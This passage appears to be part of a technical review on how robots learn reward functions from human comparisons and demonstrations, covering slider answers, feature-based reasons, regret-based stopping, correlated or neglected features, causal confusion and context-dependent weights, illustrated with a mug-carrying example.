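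The slider relies on people being able to say how strongly they prefer something, so Machina's objection to comparing strengths of preference fully applies here. Even people who accept such comparisons may use the slider inconsistently from one question to the next.

In the driving simulation, sliders raised alignment by about 0.1 with every method of choosing questions, and relative reward reached 1 with both information gain and the regret method. This was a favourable test because the simulated users followed the model except for a known amount of noise.

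Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) served a drink by following one of 120 trajectories. Participants were asked to train the robot to behave as they preferred. This makes the studies more realistic than those of Bajcsy and colleagues and of Merker and colleagues, who told participants what the robot should do. But the researchers did tell participants to pay attention to five factors: the drink, the angle of a pan, whether the drink passed over or behind the pan, the height of the path, and its speed. Participants wrote down their preferences on each factor beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent.

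Each participant answered ten questions for every method, and the researchers then checked how well the robot could predict ten further slider answers.

- With sliders, the robot predicted these answers better than with "A, B or about equal" (p < 0.001), both for random questions and for questions chosen by information gain.
- With information gain, it predicted them better than with random questions (p < 0.001). Participants also tended to rate the resulting trajectory higher, though that difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).
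- Participants' ratings of the final trajectory did not differ significantly between sliders and choices.
- Participants found choices slightly easier (p < 0.01) and did not find sliders more expressive.

Better predictions of slider answers are useful only if they lead to robot behaviour that people like more, and the studies found no such benefit. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might reveal one. They also had to assume a lot of noise to fit people's answers, which they take as a sign that their model of slider use may be wrong.

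### Asking why

Another way to get more from each comparison is to ask for the reason. After "A or B?", Basu and colleagues ask which feature is most responsible for the person's preference. Their model assumes that the person picks feature f with probability proportional to

exp(β_f × w_f × |φ_f(P) − φ_f(Q)|)

so a feature is a likely answer if it has a large weight and the two paths differ a lot in it. Here β_f is the person's reliability at naming features, which may differ from their reliability at choosing paths.

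Suppose the user prefers B to A and names the laptop. With β_f = 10, Ana would name the laptop 96% of the time, Cai 47% and Ben 22%. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling raises Ana's probability from 62% to 80%, and lowers Cai's to 16% and Ben's to 4%. The answer is also evidence about the features the user didn't name. If closeness mattered a lot to her, she might have named that instead, so the robot can lower its estimate of that weight. This inference holds only if she understood the question as a choice among all the features and had noticed each of them.

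The model treats a person's choices of path and feature as independent given the weights. It therefore allows someone to choose path B and give time as the reason, even though path A is quicker. Basu and colleagues accept this so that a person who picks the wrong path can still give useful information about the features.

They tested the method on driving, with seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In a pilot study, people chose between trajectories much more reliably when the robot also asked about features, with an average β of 5.65 compared with 1.6. This may be because the robot, to make the reasons for each choice clearer, favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, which are also easier to compare. Participants felt that the extra question helped them compare.

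In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. The robot learned a reward from each set and used each reward to produce a drive in ten new traffic situations. The students chose the drive based on questions with reasons 74% of the time. This is a better test than predicting more answers because it compares the behaviour people would get. But the sample was small, and 20 questions with reasons require up to 40 answers, so the study doesn't show that asking for reasons is the best use of a person's time. Asking for reasons also requires features that people can understand, and "Which feature mattered?" is hard to answer if the features come from a neural network.

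Participants could skip the question about the feature. In simulations for one set of true weights, the probability that the robot gave to the true weights after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016 when simulated users could skip if they were unsure. But it fell to 0.003 when the robot anticipated the skipping and chose its questions accordingly, so a more accurate model of the user doesn't guarantee better questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that this model of skipping interacts badly with volume removal.

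### Stopping when the robot knows enough

Robotics researchers usually fix the number of questions in advance, but some decision theorists study how little the robot needs to know. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) studies planning problems in which actions have uncertain results and each step earns a reward. Because people find it hard to state exact rewards, its method narrows them down only as far as needed to find a good policy. The user answers yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is above a given number.

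In the meantime, the robot follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret. For each policy, it works out the most that the user could lose compared with her best policy, under any reward that her answers still allow. It then picks the policy for which this figure is lowest. With the three mug users, the calculation is short:

| Path | Ana's regret | Ben's regret | Cai's regret | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
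| A | 0.34 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | 0.14 | 0.22 | **0.22** |
| C | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

If the robot asks nothing, it should take path B, on which its user can lose at most 0.22. Suppose it asks "A or C?" and the user, who makes no mistakes, chooses C. Only Ana and Cai would choose C, and for these two users path C has the lowest maximum regret, 0.07. If the designer considers a loss of 0.1 acceptable, the robot can stop after this one question, even though it does not know whether its user cares most about her laptop or about her distance from the robot.

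*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops this approach for additive rewards and evaluates it in autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves) and assistive technology. Regan and Boutilier assume additive independence, which lets an analyst ask about each attribute's curve separately from the scaling constants that combine the curves.

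The analyst can find a curve by using gambles that involve a single attribute. Ana valued distances of 20, 30 and 40 cm from the laptop at 0, 2 and 3, so on a scale from 0 to 1, 30 cm has a value of 2/3. If her preferences satisfy additive independence, she should be indifferent between 30 cm for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 40 cm and a one-third chance of 20 cm. She can answer without thinking about the other attributes, which helps because people struggle to weigh more than five or six at once.

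The scaling constants are the weights of the canonical form. Most robots that learn from comparisons learn only these weights, so they can't correct a curve that the designer got wrong. Asking about the curves takes more of the user's time, but the robot can save time by leaving the weights imprecise wherever precision would not improve its behaviour. The maximum regret limits the user's loss only if her reward is additive and all her answers are correct.

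### From a task description to a set of weights

The methods above take the list of features as given. Shi and Knox propose a three-step process that also chooses the features.

In the first step, the designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

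This usually produces too many variables, and some are redundant because one causes another. In the second step, the designer draws a graph of causes and effects and scores each variable on the drawbacks of including it, such as how difficult it is to measure. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover everything the designer cares about with the lowest total score. Shi and Knox prove that this is the same as finding the lowest-scoring set of variables that blocks every causal path from the root causes to the outcomes that matter, which standard network-flow algorithms can do quickly.

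Suppose the designer wants to account for damage to Ana's laptop. Tilting and jerking the mug cause spills, and a spill damages the laptop if it is exposed. Say measuring damage costs 10, spills 5, jerk 2, and tilt and exposure 1 each. The robot could measure damage directly for 10, spills and exposure for 6, or tilt, jerk and exposure for 4. The algorithm picks the last option. It leaves out spills and damage because their causes already account for them. This should prevent the kind of double counting found in the driving reward, which penalizes collisions and repairs separately.

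However, damage requires both a spill and an exposed laptop, so it depends on the product of the two. A weighted sum of tilt, jerk and exposure will penalise a tilted mug even when it is across the room from the laptop. The selected causes contain the information the robot needs, but not necessarily in a form that a sum can use. Shi and Knox follow Ng and Russell in relying on the features themselves to capture such effects, but Shi and Knox's selection step doesn't check whether the chosen features do so.

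The third step finds the weights. The robot starts with every weight between 0 and 1 and repeats a simple cycle:

1. Find a central point in the region of weights that fit all the answers so far.
2. Choose a plane through that point and the origin.
3. Invent two outcomes whose features differ in the direction at right angles to the plane, and ask which is better.
4. Keep the part of the region on the side that the answer indicates.

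With three features, the first centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives time and the laptop equal weights. The robot could therefore start by asking Ana whether she would rather save 18 seconds (0.3 on the time scale) or reduce her laptop's exposure by 0.3. She chooses to reduce the laptop's exposure, and the robot discards every set of weights in which time matters more.

Because the robot invents the outcomes, it can choose each cut exactly and round the numbers to make them easier to read. The method of Sadigh and colleagues also generates its own trajectories, but it uses a random sample of weights to estimate the volume a question would remove, whereas Shi and Knox calculate the cut directly. A drawback of inventing outcomes is that Ana must judge a description that may not match any path the robot could take.

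The number of questions is of order n log κ, where n is the number of features, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept. The formula makes sense because narrowing each of n weights by a factor of κ shrinks the volume by κⁿ, which takes n log₂ κ halvings. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 35 questions for four features and about 100 for ten. The true number could be higher or lower because "of order" omits a constant factor. Still, most household users would lose patience well before the end, and the method has no rule for stopping early when the behaviour is already good enough.

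Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or simulated users. Their main claim beyond efficiency is that the answers never conflict. This is true because each plane passes through the inside of the remaining region, so some weights fit whichever answer the person gives. But it would also be true if she answered at random, so weights that fit all her answers aren't necessarily hers.

The method finds the person's true weights only if she never makes a mistake. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 12%. A single wrong answer makes the robot permanently discard her true weights, and it can't detect the error later because it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. Mistakes also become more likely as the region of remaining weights shrinks, because each question then compares outcomes she finds almost equally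 good, unless the robot exaggerates the differences between them. A mistake between nearly equal outcomes does limited harm, since her true weights lie just outside the remaining region, but an early mistake on an important question could do much more.

Avoiding conflicts has another drawback, because a robot can find out that a weighted sum doesn't fit its user when the user's clear-cut answers contradict each other. If no conflict can arise, the robot will produce a precise set of weights whether the sum fits or not.

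## What happens when features vary together or escape the teacher's attention?

Even if a weighted sum fits a user perfectly and she never makes a mistake, her answers may not determine her weights. Suppose Ana teaches the robot while typing at her laptop. Any path that comes closer to the laptop also comes closer to her, and the two scores change by the same amount. One path scores (0.2, 0.8, 0.6) for time, laptop and person, and another scores (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). With Ana's weights of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the paths have costs of 0.60 and 0.40. Another user, Dev, has weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which give costs of 0.50 and 0.30. The second path's cost is 0.20 lower for both users, so the Boltzmann model with β = 10 gives each an 88% chance of picking it.

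Every question in this room works the same way. If time changes by Δt and the other two scores both change by d, the cost changes by

w_time Δt + w_laptop d + w_person d = w_time Δt + (w_laptop + w_person) d

The robot can learn the sum of the last two weights, which is 0.7 for both users, but it can't learn how to divide that sum, no matter how many questions it asks. This matters once Ana leaves the laptop on the table and moves to the sofa. Among the three mug paths, Ana's best is still B, but Dev's is C. If the robot uses Ana's weights to serve Dev, his regret is 0.18.

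Other fixed relationships between features limit what the robot can learn in different ways. If the robot always had to pass between the laptop and the person, so that moving away from one meant moving the same distance toward the other, it could learn only the difference between the two weights. Ana's and Dev's preferences are perfectly additive, so the ambiguity comes entirely from the room's layout.

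### When the correlation is strong but not perfect

Usually the two scores don't move in perfect step. Suppose their changes have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. After many answers, the robot's information about the sum of the two weights is roughly proportional to 1 + ρ, and its information about the difference is proportional to 1 − ρ. The posterior is therefore longer in the direction of the difference, by a factor of

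√[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

This is about 4 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 for 0.99. At 0.9, the robot needs ten times as many questions to learn the difference as it would with uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 1, it learns nothing about the difference.

A robot that keeps the whole posterior can at least act cautiously. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot draws sets of weights from its posterior and looks for the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. Suppose the robot can't tell Ana from Dev, and a fourth path scores (0.3, 0.0, 0.6), which is fairly quick and far from the laptop but close to the person. Its total penalty is 0.15 under Ana's weights and 0.45 under Dev's, compared with 0.36 and 0.31 for path C. A robot that plans with the average of their weights takes the new path, while a cautious one takes C because its worst case is better. If the user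 turns out to be Ana, though, the cautious choice gives her a penalty of 0.36 instead of 0.15.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that when the true reward is linear, the usual maximum-likelihood fit to people's comparisons converges, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic estimate leads to better policies if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

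### Irrelevant and duplicate features

Suppose an apple lies beside the laptop, and the designer has included the apple's exposure as a feature, though Ana doesn't care about it. If the two exposures always change together, the maximum-entropy update changes both weights by the same amount at every step. A robot that starts with both weights at zero will end up with 0.3 on the laptop and 0.3 on the apple, when the true weights are 0.6 and 0. The robot will behave as Ana wants until somebody moves the apple. Then it will make detours around the apple, and it will accept only 6 extra seconds to reduce the laptop's exposure by 0.1, although Ana would wait 12.

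A feature can also match the teacher's choices by chance. With ten demonstrations and eight candidate features, some irrelevant feature will probably be a little lower in the demonstrated paths than in the alternatives, and the robot will give it some weight.

Duplicate features cause a different problem because they change what the robot believes before it asks anything. Suppose the designer measures the exposure of the laptop's keyboard and screen separately. The two rise and fall together in every room, so the robot never needs to know how Ana's concern divides between them. If the robot starts by treating all positive weights that add up to 1 as equally likely, a single laptop feature has a 50% chance of mattering more than time. With two laptop features, the chance that their combined weight exceeds the weight on time is 75%.

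A prior that pulls every weight towards zero has a similar bias. If the penalty grows with the square of the weight, two weights of 0.3 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 0.6, so the robot more readily infers a strong concern for the laptop when two features share it. A designer who splits one concern into several features therefore makes it more important, perhaps without meaning to. Enough answers from Ana would overcome either bias, but after ten or twenty the robot's initial assumptions still affect its estimates.

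### Causal confusion

A robot that divides weight wrongly between features that vary together can still predict its user's answers very well, because the test questions usually have the same correlations as the training questions. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means that a learner relies on something that merely accompanies what the person wants.

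Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program with a known reward supplied 52,326 comparisons, and a neural network learned a reward from them. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
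|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the worse robot scored higher under the learned reward, so the problem was the reward, not the search for good behaviour.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward. The robot folded its arm and spun at speeds far above those in the training data. Even a small weight on an irrelevant feature can dominate the total reward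 if the robot can make that feature's value large enough.

Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the confusion involved a relevant feature. Random errors in the answers made the robots behave much worse, even though accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

These networks could go wrong in more ways than a sum of four hand-picked features can. But the feeding error could easily occur in a weighted sum too, if the designer supplied the signed difference as a feature.

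*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) later tested remedies on six small grid-world tasks with deliberately correlated features. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Because successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, a learner may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Choosing questions by information gain or volume removal often gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the standard method. Both criteria had to choose from a fixed set of recordings, which limits how much they can help if the recordings rarely separate the two features. Sorting the recordings into a complete ranking did better on most tasks, but the evidence is modest, with only five runs per task.

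Another remedy is to ask for reasons, as Basu and colleagues did with their question about features. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. When the reward was learned without reasons, the swap reduced its accuracy on comparisons from 98% to 54%, barely better than guessing.

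The method turns each trajectory and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder, and trains the reward so that the first part explains the person's choice. When the robot learned picking and placing together, this raised accuracy after the swap to 82%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task raised the method's accuracy to 91% but barely helped the other methods tested. The advantage was smaller when the robot learned four tasks (77% against 71% for picking). A program also supplied a correct reason every time, whereas real users would sometimes give vague or mistaken ones.

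### Features that the teacher neglects

A person's attention can hide a weight even when the features vary separately. Guiding a robot arm while keeping the mug upright, low, and away from both the laptop and a person is difficult, and most people will neglect something. Merker and colleagues, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own reliability β_i in the Boltzmann model:

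P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(ξ) )

Only the product β_i w_i affects the demonstrations. If the robot passes Ana at widely varying distances in her demonstrations, the product for closeness is near zero. She may not mind closeness (w_i = 0), or she may not have been watching for it (β_i = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true.

Their method looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, since people who care about a feature and attend to it tend to keep it steady. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the robot needs something to compare with:

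1. It simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.
2. It measures how much each feature varies in the user's own demonstrations.
3. For each possible set of neglected features, it calculates how probable this variation would be, and picks the most probable set. A language model judges which features matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about the apple.
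4. It names the neglected features and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.

When the robot learns the weights, it treats the first demonstrations as evidence mainly about the features the user paid attention to, and the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the features the robot named.

The calculation in the third step assumes that the features' variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If Ana sits at her laptop and carefully steers the robot around it, the robot's distance from her will stay steady too. The robot will conclude that she attended to both distances and won't ask about the one she overlooked.

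Twelve people tried the method with a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals of the task and gave the robot a fixed set of initial demonstrations that neglected one feature. Participants then guided the arm by hand under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's preferred paths, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards.

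| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its own attempt | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but the gain was small and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, the reward fell by 0.017 even after explanations. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people where to focus. That is reasonable, but it means the explanation did not clearly produce better demonstrations by itself.

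People who focused on the named feature became less careful about the others. When the robot asked about distance to the person, the spread in participants' distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. The named feature varied more too. Some participants read "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others read it as a request to stay as far away as possible.

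### Asking about neglected features

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The standard approach begins with the posterior from the demonstrations and picks questions by information gain. But if Ana neglected closeness in her demonstrations, the robot may start out confident that closeness doesn't matter and waste its first questions correcting that belief.

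Their robot revises its estimates of the feature weights before it asks any questions. It keeps its estimates for features that the person taught well. For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible. For features that seem irrelevant, it assumes a weight near zero, with more confidence the more often a language model, queried ten times, labels the feature irrelevant. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically favours questions about them.

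Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, with one or two neglected features in each. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene with a sharp utensil, where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only held irrelevant features near zero improved less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading estimates. But if the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature, it discards a good estimate and starts from a worse position.

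Their coffee-task study, with 12 participants, tested the edited prior and explanations separately and together. When giving explanations, the robot named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it as they compared paths. After ten questions, the edited prior and the explanations had each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it most. Participants found the questions easier with explanations, and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100 instead of 25. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study is therefore good evidence that the questions help, but it doesn't test whether the robot can identify what a real teacher overlooked.

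### Why one feature at a time is not enough

In the simulations, explanations eventually made the robot's performance worse. With one neglected feature, the robot that used both the edited prior and explanations improved quickly, peaked after a few questions, and then declined. With the standard prior, the robot that used explanations levelled off below the one that didn't.

A person who attends only to the laptop reveals that she prefers less exposure, but not how much time she would give up for it. Suppose Ana compares pairs of paths whose laptop exposure differs by 0.3, ignores everything else, and picks the safer path every time. With β = 10, a laptop weight of 0.6 predicts each of these answers with a probability of 86%, and a weight of 0.9 predicts it with 94%. After ten answers, the odds of 0.9 over 0.6 have grown by a factor of 2.4. Only mistakes would lower those odds, and someone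 who compares paths on a single feature makes few.

As that weight grows, the others must shrink, because the robot limits the overall size of the weights. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector. If the weights instead add up to 1, a laptop weight of 0.9 leaves 0.075 for time and 0.025 for closeness, assuming these two keep their proportions. The robot would then accept a detour of 72 seconds to reduce the exposure by 0.1, whereas Ana would accept only 12 seconds. The robot had learned the other two weights correctly from her demonstrations, but they became too small after it asked questions unrelated to them.

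Some participants noticed the gap. One was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing personally. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should draw the person's attention to more features as it becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this. A robot that already knows Ana wants the mug away from her laptop could ask how much delay she would accept to keep it farther away.

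The real participants did better with explanations even under the standard prior, contrary to the simulations. This is probably because a simulated user without an explanation considers every feature, so directing her attention can only remove information, whereas a real person is already overlooking something. The study stopped at ten questions per task, so the decline seen in the simulations might still appear with more.

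### How to separate the features

The most direct remedy is to teach the robot in more than one scene. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner who watches an agent behave optimally in environments the learner chooses. If the learner can choose any environment, a few are enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from having seen too few situations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough, but that the result is stable only if the equations they produce are well conditioned, which roughly means that the second environment must not be nearly the same as the first. Moving Ana's laptop a few centimetres along her desk would satisfy the theory but hardly help the robot, so it would be better to move the laptop to another table.

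The cube experiments support this. When Hwang and colleagues trained a robot from images on the picking task alone, without reasons, its accuracy after the colour swap was 17%, so it was mostly following colour. Adding three more training tasks, two of which had a larger cube of the other colour, raised its accuracy to 53%, which is still close to guessing.

A user can also change the scene on purpose. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, replay the same robot motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the robot's motion stays fixed, only the moved object can explain the edit. The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot should avoid only the laptop. When they corrected the robot's motion, none of their models learned that the laptop was the reason, and all of them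 heavily penalized the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, only the model that describes each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. The tests covered learning a feature, not its weight. The researchers also made all the edits themselves, so how well ordinary users would do is unknown.

If nobody can rearrange the room, the robot can ask about simulated or invented options, as Shi and Knox do. To distinguish Ana from Dev, it only has to ask whether the user would rather reduce the laptop's exposure by 0.3 or the robot's closeness by 0.3. Simulated options help only if they include such trade-offs. Merker and colleagues generated paths for a real arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat, in a kitchen so small that few paths stayed clear of both. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat or the stove, the standard method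 still took the knife too close to the neglected one after ten questions. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, which varied widely and was only weakly correlated with the distances, even random questions worked about as well as the edited prior.

Finally, the designer can remove redundant features, for example by merging the keyboard and the screen or by using the causal graph from Shi and Knox's method. The designer should merge two features only if they will never vary separately while the robot is working, and a high correlation in the training data doesn't establish that. Ana's closeness to the robot and her laptop's exposure were perfectly correlated while she sat at her desk. If the designer had merged them, the robot could never have learned the difference, even after she moved to the sofa.

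## What if the importance of one feature depends on another?

Teaching a robot in several scenes helps it separate two weights, but only if each weight stays the same from one scene to the next. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. The robot may pass right over the stove when the stove is off, but should keep further away the hotter the stove gets. No fixed weight on distance from the stove fits both cases. Ana's first mug has the same problem, because she minds tilt only when the mug is full.

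### One weight for two situations

Suppose Ana loses one point for each second she waits and 10 points for a spill. She will wait up to 10 seconds for the robot to keep a full mug level, but she won't wait at all for an empty one. On each trip, keeping the mug level adds between 0 and 10 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. Half the mugs are full. When the robot asks which path she prefers, Ana chooses the level path for every full mug and the tilted path for every empty one.

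A linear reward has a single weight for tilt. Adding a weight for fullness doesn't help, because the mug is equally full on both paths and the extra term adds the same amount to both rewards. If the robot knows what Ana's time is worth and assumes a fixed β, the best-fitting penalty for tilt is 5 points. The robot will then spill a full mug whenever keeping it level would take more than five seconds, and it will waste up to five seconds keeping an empty mug level.

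If 80% of the mugs had been full during training, the penalty would have been about 8. The learned weight therefore depends partly on how often the mug was full. A robot that learned while serving coffee will be too cautious when it clears the table.

If the robot also estimates β, the best fit is β = 0, which would mean that Ana answers at random. This happens because she chooses the level path half the time at every delay, so the length of the delay seems to make no difference to her. She has made no mistakes, but a consistent user can look unreliable when the reward can't express an interaction between features.

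The robot could learn separate weights for each situation, but ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, make 1,024 situations. It would also have to learn each set of weights from scratch.

### Product features

For Ana's mug, it is enough to add one feature, made by multiplying fullness by tilt. But a designer who doesn't know which of n features interact has to add a product for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which brings the total to n(n + 1)/2 weights. By Shi and Knox's formula, this raises the number of questions from about 35 to about 100 for four features, and from about 100 to almost 700 for ten.

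The designer can leave out most of these products by separating what the robot controls from what it doesn't. The robot controls tilt, but it usually can't choose whether the mug is full or the stove is hot. With three features and two such conditions, multiplying each feature by each condition gives only six products.

Multiplying two features also assumes a particular relationship between their values and the penalty. If the feature is closeness to the stove times heat, doubling the heat doubles the penalty at any given distance. One participant in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study wanted the robot to stay at least half a countertop away if the stove was on at all. A product of heat and closeness can't represent this threshold.

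### Sums over small groups of attributes

A more general approach lets each term of the sum depend on a small group of attributes. A reward with generalized additive independence (GAI) has the form

u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + u_2(x_{I_2}) + … + u_m(x_{I_m})

where each I_j is a group of attributes, x_{I_j} gives their levels, and the groups may overlap. If every group contains one attribute, this is an ordinary additive reward. If one group contains all of them, it can be any reward at all.

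Peter Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 and proved that it applies exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries for which every combination of levels within a group is equally likely in both. Once fullness and tilt are in the same group, Ana's preference between the two mug lotteries no longer violates this condition, because only one of the lotteries can produce a full, tilted mug.

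Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give an example with exam marks. The examiner cares about science. Among students with 40 in mathematics, she prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Among students with 80 in mathematics, she prefers the one who is better at languages. No sum of three separate terms can produce both preferences. A sum with mathematics and physics in one group can, for example

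max(mathematics, physics) + ½ × languages

which gives 120 against 105 in the first case and 120 against 125 in the second.

Grouping features into small sets can make large problems manageable. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) study car rental with 26 attributes, which allow about 62 billion configurations. They use 378 numbers to model a customer's preferences, with 13 groups of at most five attributes each.

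Finding these numbers is harder than in an additive reward because the total reward doesn't uniquely determine terms that share an attribute. Suppose fullness affects how much Ana minds both tilt and closeness to the laptop, so her reward is u_1(tilt, fullness) + u_2(fullness, distance). An analyst could add 15 to u_1 and subtract 15 from u_2 whenever the mug is full without changing any total.

| Mug | u_1 before | u_1 after |
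|---|---|---|
| Full, level | 0 | 15 |
| Full, tilted | −10 | 5 |
| Empty, level | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, tilted | 0 | 0 |

After the change, u_1 ranks a spill above an empty, level mug, even though Ana's preferences are the same. So the analyst can't find u_1 just by asking her to rate combinations of tilt and fullness.

The solution is to choose a reference level for each attribute, say t_0 for tilt and d_0 for distance. Then

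u(t, f, d) = u(t, f, d_0) + u(t_0, f, d) − u(t_0, f, d_0)

where t, f and d are tilt, fullness and distance. Every term on the right is the value of a complete outcome, which Ana can judge. Braziunas and Boutilier show that most questions don't even need complete outcomes. To ask about tilt and fullness, the analyst only has to fix the attributes that share a group with either of them, which here means the distance to the laptop. Ana can ignore the duration of the trip and everything else. Two questions about complete outcomes for each group then put all the groups on the same scale.

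In tests with simulated customers, questions chosen for their expected benefit to the final decision cut the error by at least half after 50 questions, while random questions cut it by at most 20% after 100. Braziunas and Boutilier used minimax regret on the same car-rental problem and reduced the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. That is few for 378 unknown numbers, but more than most household users would answer. Many of the questions also involve gambles, which confuse real people but not simulated customers. In both papers, the researchers already knew which attributes belonged together.

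Grabisch and Labreuche dispute that reference levels give the terms a clear meaning. In one of their examples, the reward never falls when an attribute improves, but one of its terms is −min(x_1, x_2), which falls when both x_1 and x_2 improve. A designer who read that term on its own would think the person wanted less of both. They prove that the designer can always find terms without this fault if each attribute has finitely many levels, no term has more than two attributes, and an improvement in one attribute never makes an outcome worse. With such terms, it is also much easier to guarantee that the learned reward never treats a safer path as worse, because the number of conditions to check grows with the square of the problem's size instead of exponentially.

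### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and let the context reshape each feature before the robot adds them up. When the reward is linear, it has the form

R(s) = Σ_i w_i φ′_i(φ_i(s), s)

where φ_i is the original feature, such as distance from the stove, and φ′_i is the calibrated feature. A small neural network computes φ′_i from the original feature and the whole state, so nobody has to tell the robot which parts of the state matter. When the stove is off, φ′_i should be the same at every distance.

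Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the stove's heat changes how much distance matters for safety, but not how much a person values safety. A feature that grows with heat and a weight that grows with heat are mathematically equivalent. But in practice, changing the feature lets the robot learn the effect of heat once and reuse it in other tasks, where the weights may be different.

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature, given the context. If the mug is close to the laptop in both states but full in only one, Ana will pick the state with the empty mug. She can also answer that the states are equal, which teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. A person making an ordinary choice between paths can't compare contexts this way, because the stove is equally hot on both. The robot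 fits φ′_i to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, then learns the weights from ordinary preference questions.

A weakness of comparisons is that they show which of two states is better more clearly than how much better it is. Ana's answers may show that being close to the stove is worse at high heat than at medium heat, but if she never makes a mistake, they don't show how much worse. The weighted sum needs this information to trade the stove off against other features.

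Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and two conditions. One condition was the stove's heat, and the other was the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The rival methods learned a shared set of features from preferences in up to 50 training tasks. The researchers report that calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, and that accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher after five to ten questions. The largest gain was from 65.3% to 80.2% of comparisons predicted correctly.

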